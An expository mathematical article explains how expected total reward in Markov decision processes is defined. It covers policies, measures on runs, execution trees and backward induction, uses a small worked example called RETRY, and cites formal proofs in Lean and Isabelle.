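# Expected reward in Markov decision processes and the tree of histories that yields it

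## Markov decision processes, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state in steps. At each step a decision-maker chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. A step may also bring a reward or a cost. People most often want to know the expected total reward, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, averaged over the chance outcomes. Operations researchers use MDPs to plan stock orders and machine maintenance. Computer scientists use them to analyse randomised algorithms and communication protocols, and to describe the environment in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

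Averaging rewards is straightforward where the model gives probabilities. It gives none for the choice of action, and most of the subtlety of expected reward comes from this.

### Where the model came from

The name goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, took up the case of a machine that makes one item after another and may fail in several places. At each stage the operator can carry on, inspect a possible source of trouble, or fit new parts without looking. The state of the system is a list of numbers, one per source of trouble, each counting the items produced since someone last examined that source. Bellman numbered the states from 1 to $M$ and wrote the lowest expected cost of producing $N$ items, starting in state $i$, as

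$$f_N(i) = \min_q \Big[\, b_i(q) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij}(q)\, f_{N-1}(j) \Big].$$

Here $q$ is a decision, $b_i(q)$ its immediate cost, and $a_{ij}(q)$ the probability that it takes the system from $i$ to $j$. Bellman proved that if every decision gives every state at least some fixed positive probability of coming next, then for large $N$ the optimal total grows in proportion to $N$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. That condition rules out a final state, so the total never stops growing and it is natural to compute a rate. If the process can end, the total itself becomes the interesting quantity.

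It is debatable whether Bellman was the first to study MDPs. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, many experts give that credit to Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games, because a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. They date the systematic study of MDPs from Ronald Howard's 1960 book, which grew out of a problem about mail-order catalogues. Howard (2002) recalled that the problem had about 50 states, one transition per season, and a reward equal to the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. The best mailing policy was not the one with the highest immediate return, and the predicted gain of a few percent came to several million dollars a year. Howard was already writing a thesis in 1957 and did not know of Bellman's ideas on improving policies step by step.

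### The parts of the model

These definitions follow *J-P* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024), which connects MDPs to the analysis of probabilistic programs. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a given $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to 1 if $a$ is available in $s$ and to 0 otherwise. Every state has at least one available action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

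RETRY, in which someone has a job to finish, is about the smallest MDP where choice and chance both matter. Its one active state, *start*, has two actions. *Pay* costs 3 and finishes the job. *Try* costs 1 whether or not it succeeds; it finishes the job with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the process in *start*. Once the job is finished, the process stays forever in the state *done*, where the only action is to do nothing, at no cost. The theory calls these costs rewards, because a reward is just a number that accumulates.

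A history is a finite record of the process so far, such as "start, try, start, try, start" after two failures. A run is one complete course of the process. A run that reaches *done* is still infinite, because *done* loops back to itself, but the loop adds no reward, so a run that succeeds on the second try has a total reward of 2. In the one run of RETRY that never reaches *done*, every try fails. Its total reward is infinite and its probability is zero.

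### Policies

A policy is a rule that picks an action after every history. Katoen's (2018) lecture slides, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, list "scheduler", "strategy" and "adversary" as other names for a policy. Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and the policy is said to have resolved the choices.

A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Without randomization, RETRY has exactly two: always try, and pay at once. The plan "try once, then pay" is history-dependent, because it takes different actions in the same state according to whether a try has already failed. Feinberg and Shwartz call a rule a "Markov policy" if it uses only the current state and the number of steps so far. That is enough information for this plan, since being in *start* after one step can only mean that one try has failed.

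Puterman and Chan (2022) point out in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that the sequence of states under a history-dependent policy need not be a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities. Katoen solves this by using whole histories as the states. Any policy then yields a Markov chain, usually an infinite one even when the MDP is finite.

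A randomised policy picks a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. In RETRY one could, on every visit to *start*, pay with probability 1/3 and try with probability 2/3. Feinberg and Shwartz, who use "stationary" to mean memoryless, note that authors disagree on whether the word excludes randomising and whether a plain "policy" may randomise. Batz and colleagues allow only policies that don't randomise, and they record only the states in a history. This loses no information, because the actions can be reconstructed from the states and the policy.

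### One process, many expected rewards

The three plain policies for RETRY give three different expected totals.

- Paying at once costs 3, with no chance involved.
- Under "always try", the first try is certain, the second happens with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. Each costs 1, so the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.
- Trying once and then paying costs 1 for the try and, with probability 1/2, a further 3. That makes 2.5.

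A short argument covers every other policy too, however much it remembers or randomises. Let $Q$ be the probability that the policy ever pays the 3, and let $T$ be the expected number of tries. Each visit to *start* ends the job with probability at least 1/2, so the job ends with probability 1, either by payment or by a successful try. Every try succeeds with probability 1/2, so the chance of ending by a successful try is $T/2$. Hence $T/2 + Q = 1$, which gives $T = 2 - 2Q$, and the expected total is

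$$T + 3Q = 2 + Q.$$

| Policy | Kind | Chance of ever paying 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try | memoryless | 0 | 2 |
| Try once, then pay | history-dependent | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Pay with probability 1/3 on each visit | memoryless, randomised | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Pay at once | memoryless | 1 | 3 |

Since $Q$ lies between 0 and 1, no policy averages less than 2 and none averages more than 3.

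RETRY has no single expected reward, because the value depends on the policy. Katoen makes the same point with two coins, one fair and one that lands tails with probability 5/6. If nobody has said how a coin is picked, the probability of tails is undefined. Once the pick is settled, it is 1/2 or 5/6. Katoen's slides warn against treating the options as equally likely when nothing specifies the choice. In RETRY, tossing a fair coin between *pay* and *try* on each visit gives an expected total of 2⅔, but this is the value of just one policy and has no better claim than the others to be the value of the process.

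An MDP has a range of expected rewards, depending on the policy that resolves its choices. The minimal expected reward is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the expected totals over all policies, and the maximal expected reward is the supremum (the least upper bound). For RETRY they are 2 and 3. The minimum is relevant to someone who controls the action and wants to keep the total low. If someone else controls the action, the maximum is relevant, because the expected total cannot exceed it whatever they choose. Katoen's slides give typical examples of such outside choices, including the order in which a computer interleaves parallel processes and the behaviour of an unknown attacker. For each bound, RETRY has a policy that attains it, but this is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many states.

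Randomising did not widen the range of expected totals in RETRY, and the same is true much more generally. A randomised policy amounts to a lottery over deterministic policies, so its expected total is an average of theirs and can't fall outside their bounds. Randomising can help when more than one total matters. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves along a line towards a goal. A fast step covers two units and breaks the robot with probability 0.3; a slow step covers one unit and breaks it with probability 0.05. With the goal five units away, the safest policy gets there with probability about 0.86 and leaves 1.29 units of time on average, while the fastest gets there with probability 0.49 and leaves 2.81. If the target is a probability of 0.74 together with 2.09 units of time, no deterministic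 policy meets it, but a single coin toss at the start between the safest policy and a somewhat riskier one does. Verscht and colleagues note that for a single total, deterministic policies are enough whenever an optimum exists.

### Default conventions

Unless we say otherwise, we make three assumptions, following Batz and colleagues. Rewards are non-negative and may be infinite. The states are countable, meaning they can be listed, though the list may be infinite. Branching is finite, meaning each state has finitely many actions and each action has finitely many possible next states.

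When rewards are non-negative, the running sum over a run never decreases, so it either converges to a number or grows to infinity. Batz and colleagues allow infinity as a value because a simple program can stop with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected running time, and the older theorems they build on exclude such cases by assumption. This requires the rule $0 \cdot \infty = 0$, so that an infinite reward behind a step with probability 0 adds nothing to the expected reward.

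Other sources make different assumptions. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) allows negative rewards and states with infinitely many successors. The University of Alberta's course notes, *Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, start with finitely many states and discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Puterman and Chan write costs as negative rewards, so the goal is always to maximise. When rewards must be non-negative, costs are instead written as positive numbers and minimised, as in RETRY.

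RETRY also attaches rewards to actions, whereas Batz and colleagues attach them to states and collect them on entry. RETRY can be translated to their convention by adding two states: *paid*, with reward 3, which leads to *done*, and *tried*, with reward 1, which leads to *done* or back to *start* with probability 1/2 each. Every run collects the same total as before, so the expected total is unchanged, but a try now takes two steps, so the expected reward after exactly $n$ steps differs between the two versions. Translating from state rewards to action rewards is easier, since every action in a state can carry that state's reward.

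Some authors make the reward depend on the next state as well. Puterman and Chan reduce that to a reward on the action by averaging over the possible next states:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, r(s,a,s').$$

This keeps every expected total but can alter how the totals spread around it.

### Three ways to define the value

The minimal and maximal expected reward each have three common definitions. The first is the lowest or highest value, over all policies, of the average total reward across a policy's complete runs. The second is computed by unfolding the process into the tree of its histories and working back from the ends of the branches, averaging over random outcomes and taking the smallest or largest value over the available actions. The third is the least solution of an equation in which a state's value is its reward plus the expected value of the next state under the minimizing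 or maximizing action.

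## Defining the value as an average over runs

Averaging the total reward over complete runs requires a probability distribution over those runs, which takes some care to define because they are infinite. Probability theorists first assign probabilities to finite histories, where the arithmetic is easy, and then extend them to complete runs.

### The probability of a history

Fix a starting state $s_0$ and a policy $\sigma$. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

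$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(s_0 s_1 \dots s_n) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P\big(s_i,\ \sigma(s_0 \dots s_i),\ s_{i+1}\big).$$

Under "always try" in RETRY, the history in which the first two tries fail has probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. Under "pay at once" it has probability 0. If the policy randomises, each step is also multiplied by the probability that the policy picks the action taken, a factor that the University of Alberta notes include in their version of the formula. For the policy that pays with probability 1/3 on each visit, two failed tries in a row have probability (2/3 · 1/2)² = 1/9.

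For each $n$, these numbers add up to 1 over the histories from $s_0$ with exactly $n$ steps, so they form a probability distribution over those histories. They don't form a distribution over all finite histories from $s_0$ because, as Batz and colleagues point out, their sum is then infinite. Histories of different lengths can overlap, since a run that begins with two failed tries also begins with one failed try.

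If an MDP runs for a fixed number of steps, a finite sum over the histories of that length is enough to define its expected reward. UNH Elite Team's *Probability* (2025), a blueprint for a formalisation in the proof checker Lean, uses this definition.

### From histories to infinite runs

Without a deadline, the obvious idea is to give each infinite run its own probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its steps. This happens to work for "always try" in RETRY. The run that succeeds on try number $k$ has probability $1/2^k$, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the run in which every try fails has probability 0.

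Summing the returns of all runs, each weighted by its probability, doesn't work in general, because the probability of an infinite run is an infinite product that can be 0. In an example from the University of Alberta notes, a policy picks each action on a run with probability 1/2, which makes the product 0. If the policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step forever, every run has probability 0, even though one of them must occur.

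The standard solution is to assign probabilities to sets of runs. For each history $h$, the set of all runs that begin with $h$ is called a cylinder set, and it gets the probability of $h$. These assignments are consistent because the runs that begin with $h$ divide according to their next step, and the probabilities of the longer histories add up to that of $h$. We can build other sets from the cylinder sets by taking complements and countable unions. For example, the event "the job gets finished" is the union over all $k$ of the events "try number $k$ succeeds", so under "always try" it has probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

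The probabilities of the cylinder sets extend to all these further sets without contradiction, and in only one way, by a theorem that Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives a precise statement and a proof checked in Lean. Suppose that for every $n$ there is a rule that turns the whole past $x_0, \dots, x_n$ into a probability distribution for $x_{n+1}$. Then, for each starting point, exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with all these rules. The theorem places no restriction on the kind of space the $x_n$ come from.

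The theorem fits MDPs because its rule can depend on the whole past, and a policy may use everything that has happened so far. The policy and the transition probabilities together form such a rule. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) motivates the theorem with a similar interaction, in which someone chooses each query based on earlier queries and their answers.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the measure exists. Carathéodory's extension theorem reduces this to a condition on sets of runs determined by finitely many steps, such as "the first three tries fail". If $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ are such sets, all with probability at least some $\varepsilon > 0$, the condition requires that some run belong to every $A_n$. Otherwise, the extended measure would give the empty set positive probability.

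Marion's proof constructs the run one state at a time.

1. For each possible next state $x$, consider the probability of $A_n$ given that the process moves to $x$. It can only fall as $n$ grows, so it has a limit $g(x)$.
2. The average of $g$ over the next states is at least $\varepsilon$, so some state $x_1$ has $g(x_1) \ge \varepsilon$.
3. The same argument from $x_1$ gives a state $x_2$, then an $x_3$, and so on. Along the resulting run, the conditional probability of each $A_n$ never drops below $\varepsilon$.
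4. Finitely many steps decide whether a run is in $A_n$. After those steps the conditional probability is either 0 or 1, and since it is at least $\varepsilon$ it must be 1. So the run is in $A_n$, for every $n$.

Uniqueness is easier, because two measures that agree on all cylinder sets also agree on every set built from them.

### The value as an integral

Every run $\omega$ has a total reward $R(\omega)$, which may be infinite. The value of the policy is the integral of $R$ with respect to the measure on runs:

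$$V_\sigma(s_0) = \int R(\omega)\, d\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\omega).$$

With non-negative rewards this integral always exists, though it can be infinite. In RETRY, countably many runs carry all the probability, so the integral is just a weighted sum. Under "always try" the run that succeeds on try $k$ has a total of $k$, and the value is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \dots + 0 \cdot \infty = 2.$$

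The best argument for defining a measure on runs is that it lets us average any measurable quantity of a run, not just the total reward. Nearly all the quantities people care about are measurable. The expected total is not always enough to choose between policies. For example, two of the policies for RETRY have the same expected total of 2.5, but someone with a budget of 3 would prefer one to the other.

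| Policy | Expected total | Variance of the total | Chance that the total is 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try | 2 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Try once, then pay | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1/2 |
| Pay with probability 1/3 on each visit | 2.5 | 1.75 | 5/27 |
| Pay at once | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Hölzl (2016), in *Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes in Isabelle/HOL*, built a large formal development on this generality in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. For a Markov chain with countably many states, he constructs the measure on runs from each starting state $s$ and proves what he calls the iteration rule. By this rule, we can compute the average of any measurable function $f$ over the runs from $s$ by first averaging over the runs that continue through each next state $t$, then averaging the results over $t$. For example, consider the chance of a total of 4 or more under "always try". The first try costs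 1 and must fail, and the rest must total at least 3, so the chance is half the chance of a total of 3 or more. Two more such steps give 1/8.

Hölzl's development also covers fairness, the time until the process first reaches a given set of states, and long-run distributions. *Markov Models* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2025), the current version of the library, applies it to how devices pick network addresses in the ZeroConf protocol and to user anonymity in the Crowds protocol.

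### Doing without measure theory

If the total reward is all that matters and rewards are non-negative, there is a much more elementary route. Batz and colleagues, whose rewards sit on states, begin with the expected reward after exactly $n$ steps, which is a finite sum when branching is finite:

$$\mathrm{ER}^{=n}_\sigma(s_0) = \sum_{s_0 \dots s_n} \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(s_0 \dots s_n) \cdot \big(\mathrm{rew}(s_0) + \dots + \mathrm{rew}(s_n)\big).$$

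The expected reward over the first $n$ steps, $\mathrm{ER}^{=n}_\sigma$, can only grow with $n$, and the expected reward is defined as its supremum over all $n$. This supremum equals the integral of the total reward over all runs. The reward collected in the first $n$ steps depends only on a finite history, so its integral is $\mathrm{ER}^{=n}_\sigma$. Because these partial totals never decrease as $n$ grows, the monotone convergence theorem allows the limit to move inside the integral.

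Batz and colleagues then derive a second formula, which is often easier to use. Look at the reward from step $i$ alone. All the $n$-step histories that share the same first $i$ steps collect the same $\mathrm{rew}(s_i)$. Whatever the policy does afterwards, the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to 1. The contribution of step $i$ is therefore

$$\sum_{s_0 \dots s_i} \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(s_0 \dots s_i) \cdot \mathrm{rew}(s_i),$$

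and the steps after $i$ have dropped out. Adding this up over $i = 0, \dots, n$ gives a sum over all histories with at most $n$ steps, and letting $n$ grow gives

$$V_\sigma(s_0) = \sum_{\text{all histories } s_0 \dots s_m} \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(s_0 \dots s_m) \cdot \mathrm{rew}(s_m).$$

Each history contributes only the reward of its last state, multiplied by the history's probability. These probabilities add up to infinity, but that is not a problem here because each history stands for one occasion on which the process may collect a reward, and a single run can contain many such occasions.

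The formula applies to RETRY in the version with rewards on states, where each try leads through the state *tried*, which carries reward 1. Under "always try", only histories that end in *tried* contribute to the value. There is one for each number of earlier failures, and their probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the formula reproduces the earlier sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

For the same policy, the integral led to the series 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … Both series add up the same cost of 1 per try, but the integral's series does so run by run and the other does so try by try. Batz and colleagues compare their formula to the fact that the mean of a random whole number $X$ is the sum of the probabilities $\Pr(X \ge i)$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. They call the analogy vague, but it is exact for this policy, because the total cost is the number of tries and the $i$-th term of the try-by-try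 series is the probability of making at least $i$ tries.

Because no term is negative, regrouping or reordering this infinite sum does not change its total, and the sum over any finite set of histories is a lower bound on the value. If rewards can be positive or negative, the order can matter.

### Counting only the histories that reach a goal

Hartmanns and Modderman (2026), in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, also work with finite histories, but they add them up differently. Their models have finitely many states and no choices, which is what remains of a finite MDP under a memoryless policy. Rewards sit on the transitions and may be negative. They fix a set $G$ of goal states and count the reward up to the first arrival in $G$, with 0 for a run that never arrives. They define the expected reward as the integral of this quantity over runs, and then prove that it equals

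$$\sum_{h} \Pr(h) \cdot R(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories that start in $s_0$ and stop at their first goal state, and $R(h)$ is the whole reward along $h$.

None of these histories is the beginning of another, so a run can begin with at most one of them, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The theorem holds because the cylinder sets of these histories don't overlap, together they contain every run that reaches the goal, and the reward up to the goal is constant on each of them. For "always try" in RETRY with *done* as the goal, the history with $k$ tries has probability $1/2^k$ and reward $k$, so the sum is again the series 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ….

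The sum has to converge for any of this to make sense, which takes an argument when histories can be arbitrarily long. Hartmanns and Modderman reduce the question to how often a run uses a given transition, say from $a$ to $b$, on its way to a target state. The reward of a history is a weighted count of its transitions, and a finite model has only finitely many of them. If the target can be reached from $b$ at all, there is some positive probability of getting there without using the transition again. The probability $p$ of coming back to use it again is therefore below 1. Using the transition exactly $n$ times on the way to the target has probability at most $p^{\,n-1}$, so the expected number of uses is at most

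$$\sum_{n \ge 1} n\, p^{\,n-1} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}.$$

They checked this convergence proof in Isabelle and describe it as the most time-consuming part of the work. So far they have proved the theorem that equates the sum with the integral only on paper, and they list mechanising it as future work. That proof is short and uses only standard facts about measures, so the gap looks small. Still, the Isabelle proof covers the sum over histories but not yet its link to the average over runs.

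They also checked the algorithm named in the paper's title, which simplifies a model by replacing all the routes through a block of states with direct transitions. Each new transition gets the total probability of the routes it replaces and their average reward. In RETRY under "always try", simplifying everything except *done* leaves one transition from *start* to *done*, with probability 1 and reward 2. They verified in Isabelle that simplifying a model always gives a valid model, and that simplifying a small block and then a larger block containing it gives the same result as simplifying the larger block at once.

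Simplifying only part of a model can be enough to answer a question about it. For example, suppose a small program tosses coins and may end up dividing by zero, and its user wants to run it only if the chance of that error is at most 15%. The most likely single history that ends in the error has probability 1/8, which is below 15% and so does not settle the question. After a block of two states is simplified, a single history has probability 1/6, which is above 15%, so the program fails the user's condition. Two histories in the simplified model also show that the expected running time is at least 4.5. The exact value is 11, so a lower bound from a few histories can be far too low.

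Hartmanns and Modderman's formalisation is narrower than Hölzl's but needs less groundwork. Hölzl allows infinitely many states, handles choices, and can average any measurable function of a run, but he must first build the measure on infinite sequences. Hartmanns and Modderman use Isabelle's library for infinite sums and never need the measure in their checked proofs. They also allow negative rewards, while by their account Hölzl's expected rewards must be non-negative, a restriction that later Isabelle work has removed. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which verifies algorithms that compute optimal policies, extends Hölzl's construction of the measure on runs.

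### One policy at a time

All of these formulas give the value of a single policy. The minimal and maximal expected reward also require an optimisation over policies, and trying them one by one cannot work in general, because there are usually uncountably many. Suppose RETRY had no *pay* action but two kinds of try, one costing 1 and one costing 2, both with an even chance of success. A deterministic policy is then an infinite list of choices, one for each try in turn. Try number $n$ happens with probability $1/2^{n-1}$, so the expected total is

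$$2 + \sum_{n \ge 1} \frac{b_n}{2^{n-1}},$$

where $b_n$ is 1 if the policy makes try number $n$ an expensive one and 0 otherwise. Up to a factor of 2 the sum is a number written in binary, so every real number from 2 to 4 is the expected total of some policy.

Here the minimum is 2, since the cheap try is better every time. But this reasoning compares two actions at a single visit with everything else fixed, whereas the integral depends on the whole policy. In Hölzl's development, the existence of optimal policies is one of the central theorems about MDPs, and it needs its own proof after the measure is constructed. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) took ideas from Hölzl's MDPs but set up a separate model, because Hölzl focused on the properties of runs and the 2021 paper aimed to find the best policy.

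For finite MDPs, some optimal policy always has a short description, though proving this requires looking at the process one decision at a time. The University of Alberta notes point out that, without this result, it would seem unlikely that any efficient algorithm could output an optimal policy, because an unrestricted policy has an infinite description.

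## Defining the value by unfolding into a tree

Unfolding the process into a tree avoids comparing policies one at a time. We first build a tree of every history that could occur under any policy, then make the choices one by one, starting at the ends of the branches.

### The execution tree

Fix an MDP and a starting state $s_0$. The execution tree is itself an MDP, with these parts:

- Its states, which we call nodes, are the histories $h = s_0 a_0 s_1 \dots s_n$ that start in $s_0$. The root is the history that contains only $s_0$.
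- The actions available at $h$ are those available in $\mathrm{last}(h)$, the last state of $h$.
- Taking action $a$ at $h$ leads to the longer history $h\,a\,s$ with probability $P(\mathrm{last}(h), a, s)$.
- The reward of $h$ is the reward of $\mathrm{last}(h)$. If rewards sit on actions, as in RETRY, action $a$ earns at $h$ what it earns in $\mathrm{last}(h)$.

Every node except the root has exactly one parent, the same history without its last action and state, so branches never rejoin. RETRY can return to *start* many times, but each visit is a new node.

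The histories here record actions as well as states. Until a policy is chosen, the state sequence "start, done" could mean a payment of 3 or a successful try at a cost of 1, so the tree must distinguish the two. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) also records actions. Its tree stops at a chosen depth $H$, where the process stays in the same state and earns no further reward.

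Here are the first three levels of the tree for RETRY. Each node shows only the last state of its history, and the path from the root gives the rest. Costs are in brackets.

```
level 0                     level 1                     level 2

start ─┬─ pay (3) ───────── done ────────────────────── done
       └─ try (1) ─┬─ 1/2 ─ done ────────────────────── done
                   └─ 1/2 ─ start ─┬─ pay (3) ───────── done
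                                   └─ try (1) ─┬─ 1/2 ─ done

└─ 1/2 ─ start
```

Level $n$ has one *start* node, which stands for $n$ failed tries in a row, and $2n$ *done* nodes.

### Why unfolding keeps the value

The execution tree has the same minimal and maximal expected reward as the original MDP. To prove this, we match the policies on the MDP with those on the tree and show that matching policies have equal values.

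A policy on the MDP assigns an action to every history, and a memoryless policy on the tree assigns an action to every node. Since the nodes are the histories, these are the same assignments. In RETRY, "try once, then pay" depends on the history, but on the tree it is memoryless because it assigns try to the root and pay to the *start* node on level 1. Letting a policy on the tree also depend on the nodes visited earlier adds nothing, because the current node contains the path that leads to it.

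Now take a policy $\sigma$ and a history $h$ with $n$ steps, and let $h_i$ be its first $i$ steps. On the tree, the process reaches $h$ by passing through $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$. Writing $P_T$ for the tree's transition probabilities, the probability of this is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P_T\big(h_i, \sigma(h_i), h_{i+1}\big) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P\big(s_i, \sigma(h_i), s_{i+1}\big),$$

which is the probability of $h$ in the MDP. The rewards along the way are also the same, step by step. So $\sigma$ has the same expected reward over $n$ steps in both models, for every $n$, and therefore the same expected total. If every policy keeps its value, so do the infimum and the supremum over all policies.

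Katoen gives this matching for one policy at a time. If we delete from the tree every action the policy doesn't take, we get the Markov chain of histories from Katoen's slides, and each path of the MDP under that policy corresponds to exactly one path of the chain. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) extends the construction to randomised policies.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove by induction from the leaves upwards that the tree of depth $H$ has the same best value over $H$ steps as the MDP and the same set of best first actions. Matching the policies gives a stronger result, since it also covers suboptimal policies and doesn't require cutting the tree off at a finite depth.

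A similar argument works for smaller unfoldings. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) studies goals that concern a window of bounded length and adds to each state only the information those goals require. A policy on the unfolded model then becomes a policy on the original MDP that keeps the added information in memory.

### Rolling back a tree

To work backwards we need a last level, but the execution tree has none, even for RETRY. We therefore cut the tree at some depth $n$ and count only the rewards of the first $n$ steps. We need to treat the limit as $n \to \infty$ separately.

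It helps to draw each action as a node of its own. The histories are then choice nodes, where a policy picks an action, and the actions are chance nodes, where the probabilities decide what follows. Rolling back means giving every leaf the value 0 and moving towards the root. At a chance node, we average the values of the next histories and add the reward of the action. At a choice node, we take the smallest value for the minimal expected reward, or the largest for the maximal one. Writing $W_k(h)$ for the minimal value at node $h$ with $k$ steps left, we get $W_0(h) = 0$ and

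$$W_k(h) = \min_a \Big[\, r(\mathrm{last}(h), a) + \sum_{s} P(\mathrm{last}(h), a, s)\, W_{k-1}(h\,a\,s) \Big].$$

We cut RETRY at depth 2 and minimise the expected cost. At the *start* node on level 1, paying costs 3 and trying costs 1, so the value is 1. The *done* nodes have value 0. At the root, paying costs 3 and trying costs $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.5$, so the value is 1.5.

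Each further level repeats this calculation. Trying always gives the smaller value, so the minimum satisfies $W_k = 1 + \tfrac12 W_{k-1}$, which gives $2 - 2^{1-n}$ at depth $n$. Paying immediately gives the maximum, 3, because trying first and paying later gives only 2.5.

| Depth | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 3 |

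The minimum stays below 2 at every depth because an unfinished job adds no reward after the cut. As the depth grows, it tends to 2, the minimal expected reward we found by comparing whole policies.

### Why rolling back gives the best policy

Rolling back minimizes at each choice separately, but it gives the same value as minimizing the expected reward over $n$ steps across whole policies. More precisely, for every node $h$ and every $k$, $W_k(h)$ is the lowest expected reward over the next $k$ steps that any policy achieves from $h$.

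The proof is by induction on $k$. With no steps left, every policy earns 0, which is $W_0(h)$.

Now suppose the claim holds for $k-1$ steps. What a policy does from $h$ onwards consists of a first action $a$ and, for each state $s$ that can follow, a plan $\sigma_s$ for the part of the tree below $h\,a\,s$. Its expected reward over $k$ steps is

$$r(\mathrm{last}(h), a) + \sum_s P(\mathrm{last}(h), a, s)\, V^{\sigma_s}_{k-1}(h\,a\,s),$$

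where $V^{\sigma_s}_{k-1}$ is the expected reward of the plan over the remaining $k-1$ steps. Each plan appears in just one term of the sum, and the plan for one branch places no restriction on the plans for the others. We can therefore make the whole sum as small as possible by making each term as small as possible:

$$\min_{(\sigma_s)} \sum_s P(\mathrm{last}(h), a, s)\, V^{\sigma_s}_{k-1}(h\,a\,s) = \sum_s P(\mathrm{last}(h), a, s)\, \min_{\sigma_s} V^{\sigma_s}_{k-1}(h\,a\,s).$$

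By the induction hypothesis, the minimum on the right is $W_{k-1}(h\,a\,s)$. Taking the smallest result over all first actions $a$ then gives $W_k(h)$. The same proof works for the maximum.

The argument relies on moving the minimum inside the sum, which is valid because a policy may act differently in each branch. If the decision maker couldn't tell several branches apart and so had to choose the same action in all of them, the true minimum could be higher than the one computed by rolling back the tree.

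The proof also yields an optimal policy. At each choice node we record an action that attains the minimum, and together these actions form a policy whose value is the rolled-back value.

Batz and colleagues prove the theorem directly on the MDP, with rewards on states. A history of $n$ steps visits $n+1$ states, each with its own reward, so they apply the averaging and minimising step $n+1$ times to get the optimum for $n$ steps. In the version of RETRY with rewards on states, a try takes two steps, so the minimum after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps is 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Their proof also uses a single policy for all the next states instead of a separate plan for each. This works because histories that begin in different states are always different, so one policy can choose actions for them independently.

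UNH Elite Team's blueprint works on histories, as we do, and maximises expected reward. It first proves that rolling back under a fixed policy gives that policy's expected reward, then that rolling back with a maximum at each node gives at least the expected reward of any policy, including randomised ones.

### Policies that depend on the time left

The best policy for RETRY is memoryless at every depth. In general, though, an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps may need to change its behaviour as the end approaches, as *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* notes.

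We can see this by giving RETRY a deadline. Suppose a job still unfinished after $n$ steps incurs a penalty of 6. The calculation changes only in that a *start* leaf now has the value 6 instead of 0. With one step left, trying costs $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 4$, so it is better to pay 3. With two steps left, trying costs $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2.5$, so it is better to try. Trying is also better with three or more steps left. The best policy is therefore to keep trying until the last step and then pay. No memoryless policy can do this, because it requires two different actions in *start*.

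At depth $n$ this policy has an expected cost of $2 + 2^{1-n}$. Without the penalty the minimum was $2 - 2^{1-n}$, so the two costs approach 2 from opposite sides as $n$ grows.

### How fast the tree grows, and how to shrink it

RETRY's tree has only $(n+1)^2$ nodes down to level $n$, because *done* has a single action and a single next state. Most trees grow exponentially. If every state has $a$ actions and every action has $b$ possible next states, there are $(ab)^n$ histories with $n$ steps, which is more than a million when $a = b = 2$ and $n = 10$.

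Even so, rolling back takes much less work than comparing policies. With two actions, two next states and five steps, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 choice nodes. A policy can reach only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 of them, but it chooses between two actions at each, so there are $2^{31}$ policies to compare, more than two billion.

Much of the tree is usually repetition. In the formula for $W_k(h)$, the actions, rewards and probabilities depend only on the last state of $h$. By induction on $k$, the value itself then depends only on the last state and on $k$. UNH Elite Team state this as a theorem about histories. We can merge all nodes that have the same last state and the same number of steps left, and compute a single number for each group:

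$$v_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v_{k-1}(s') \Big], \qquad v_0(s) = 0.$$

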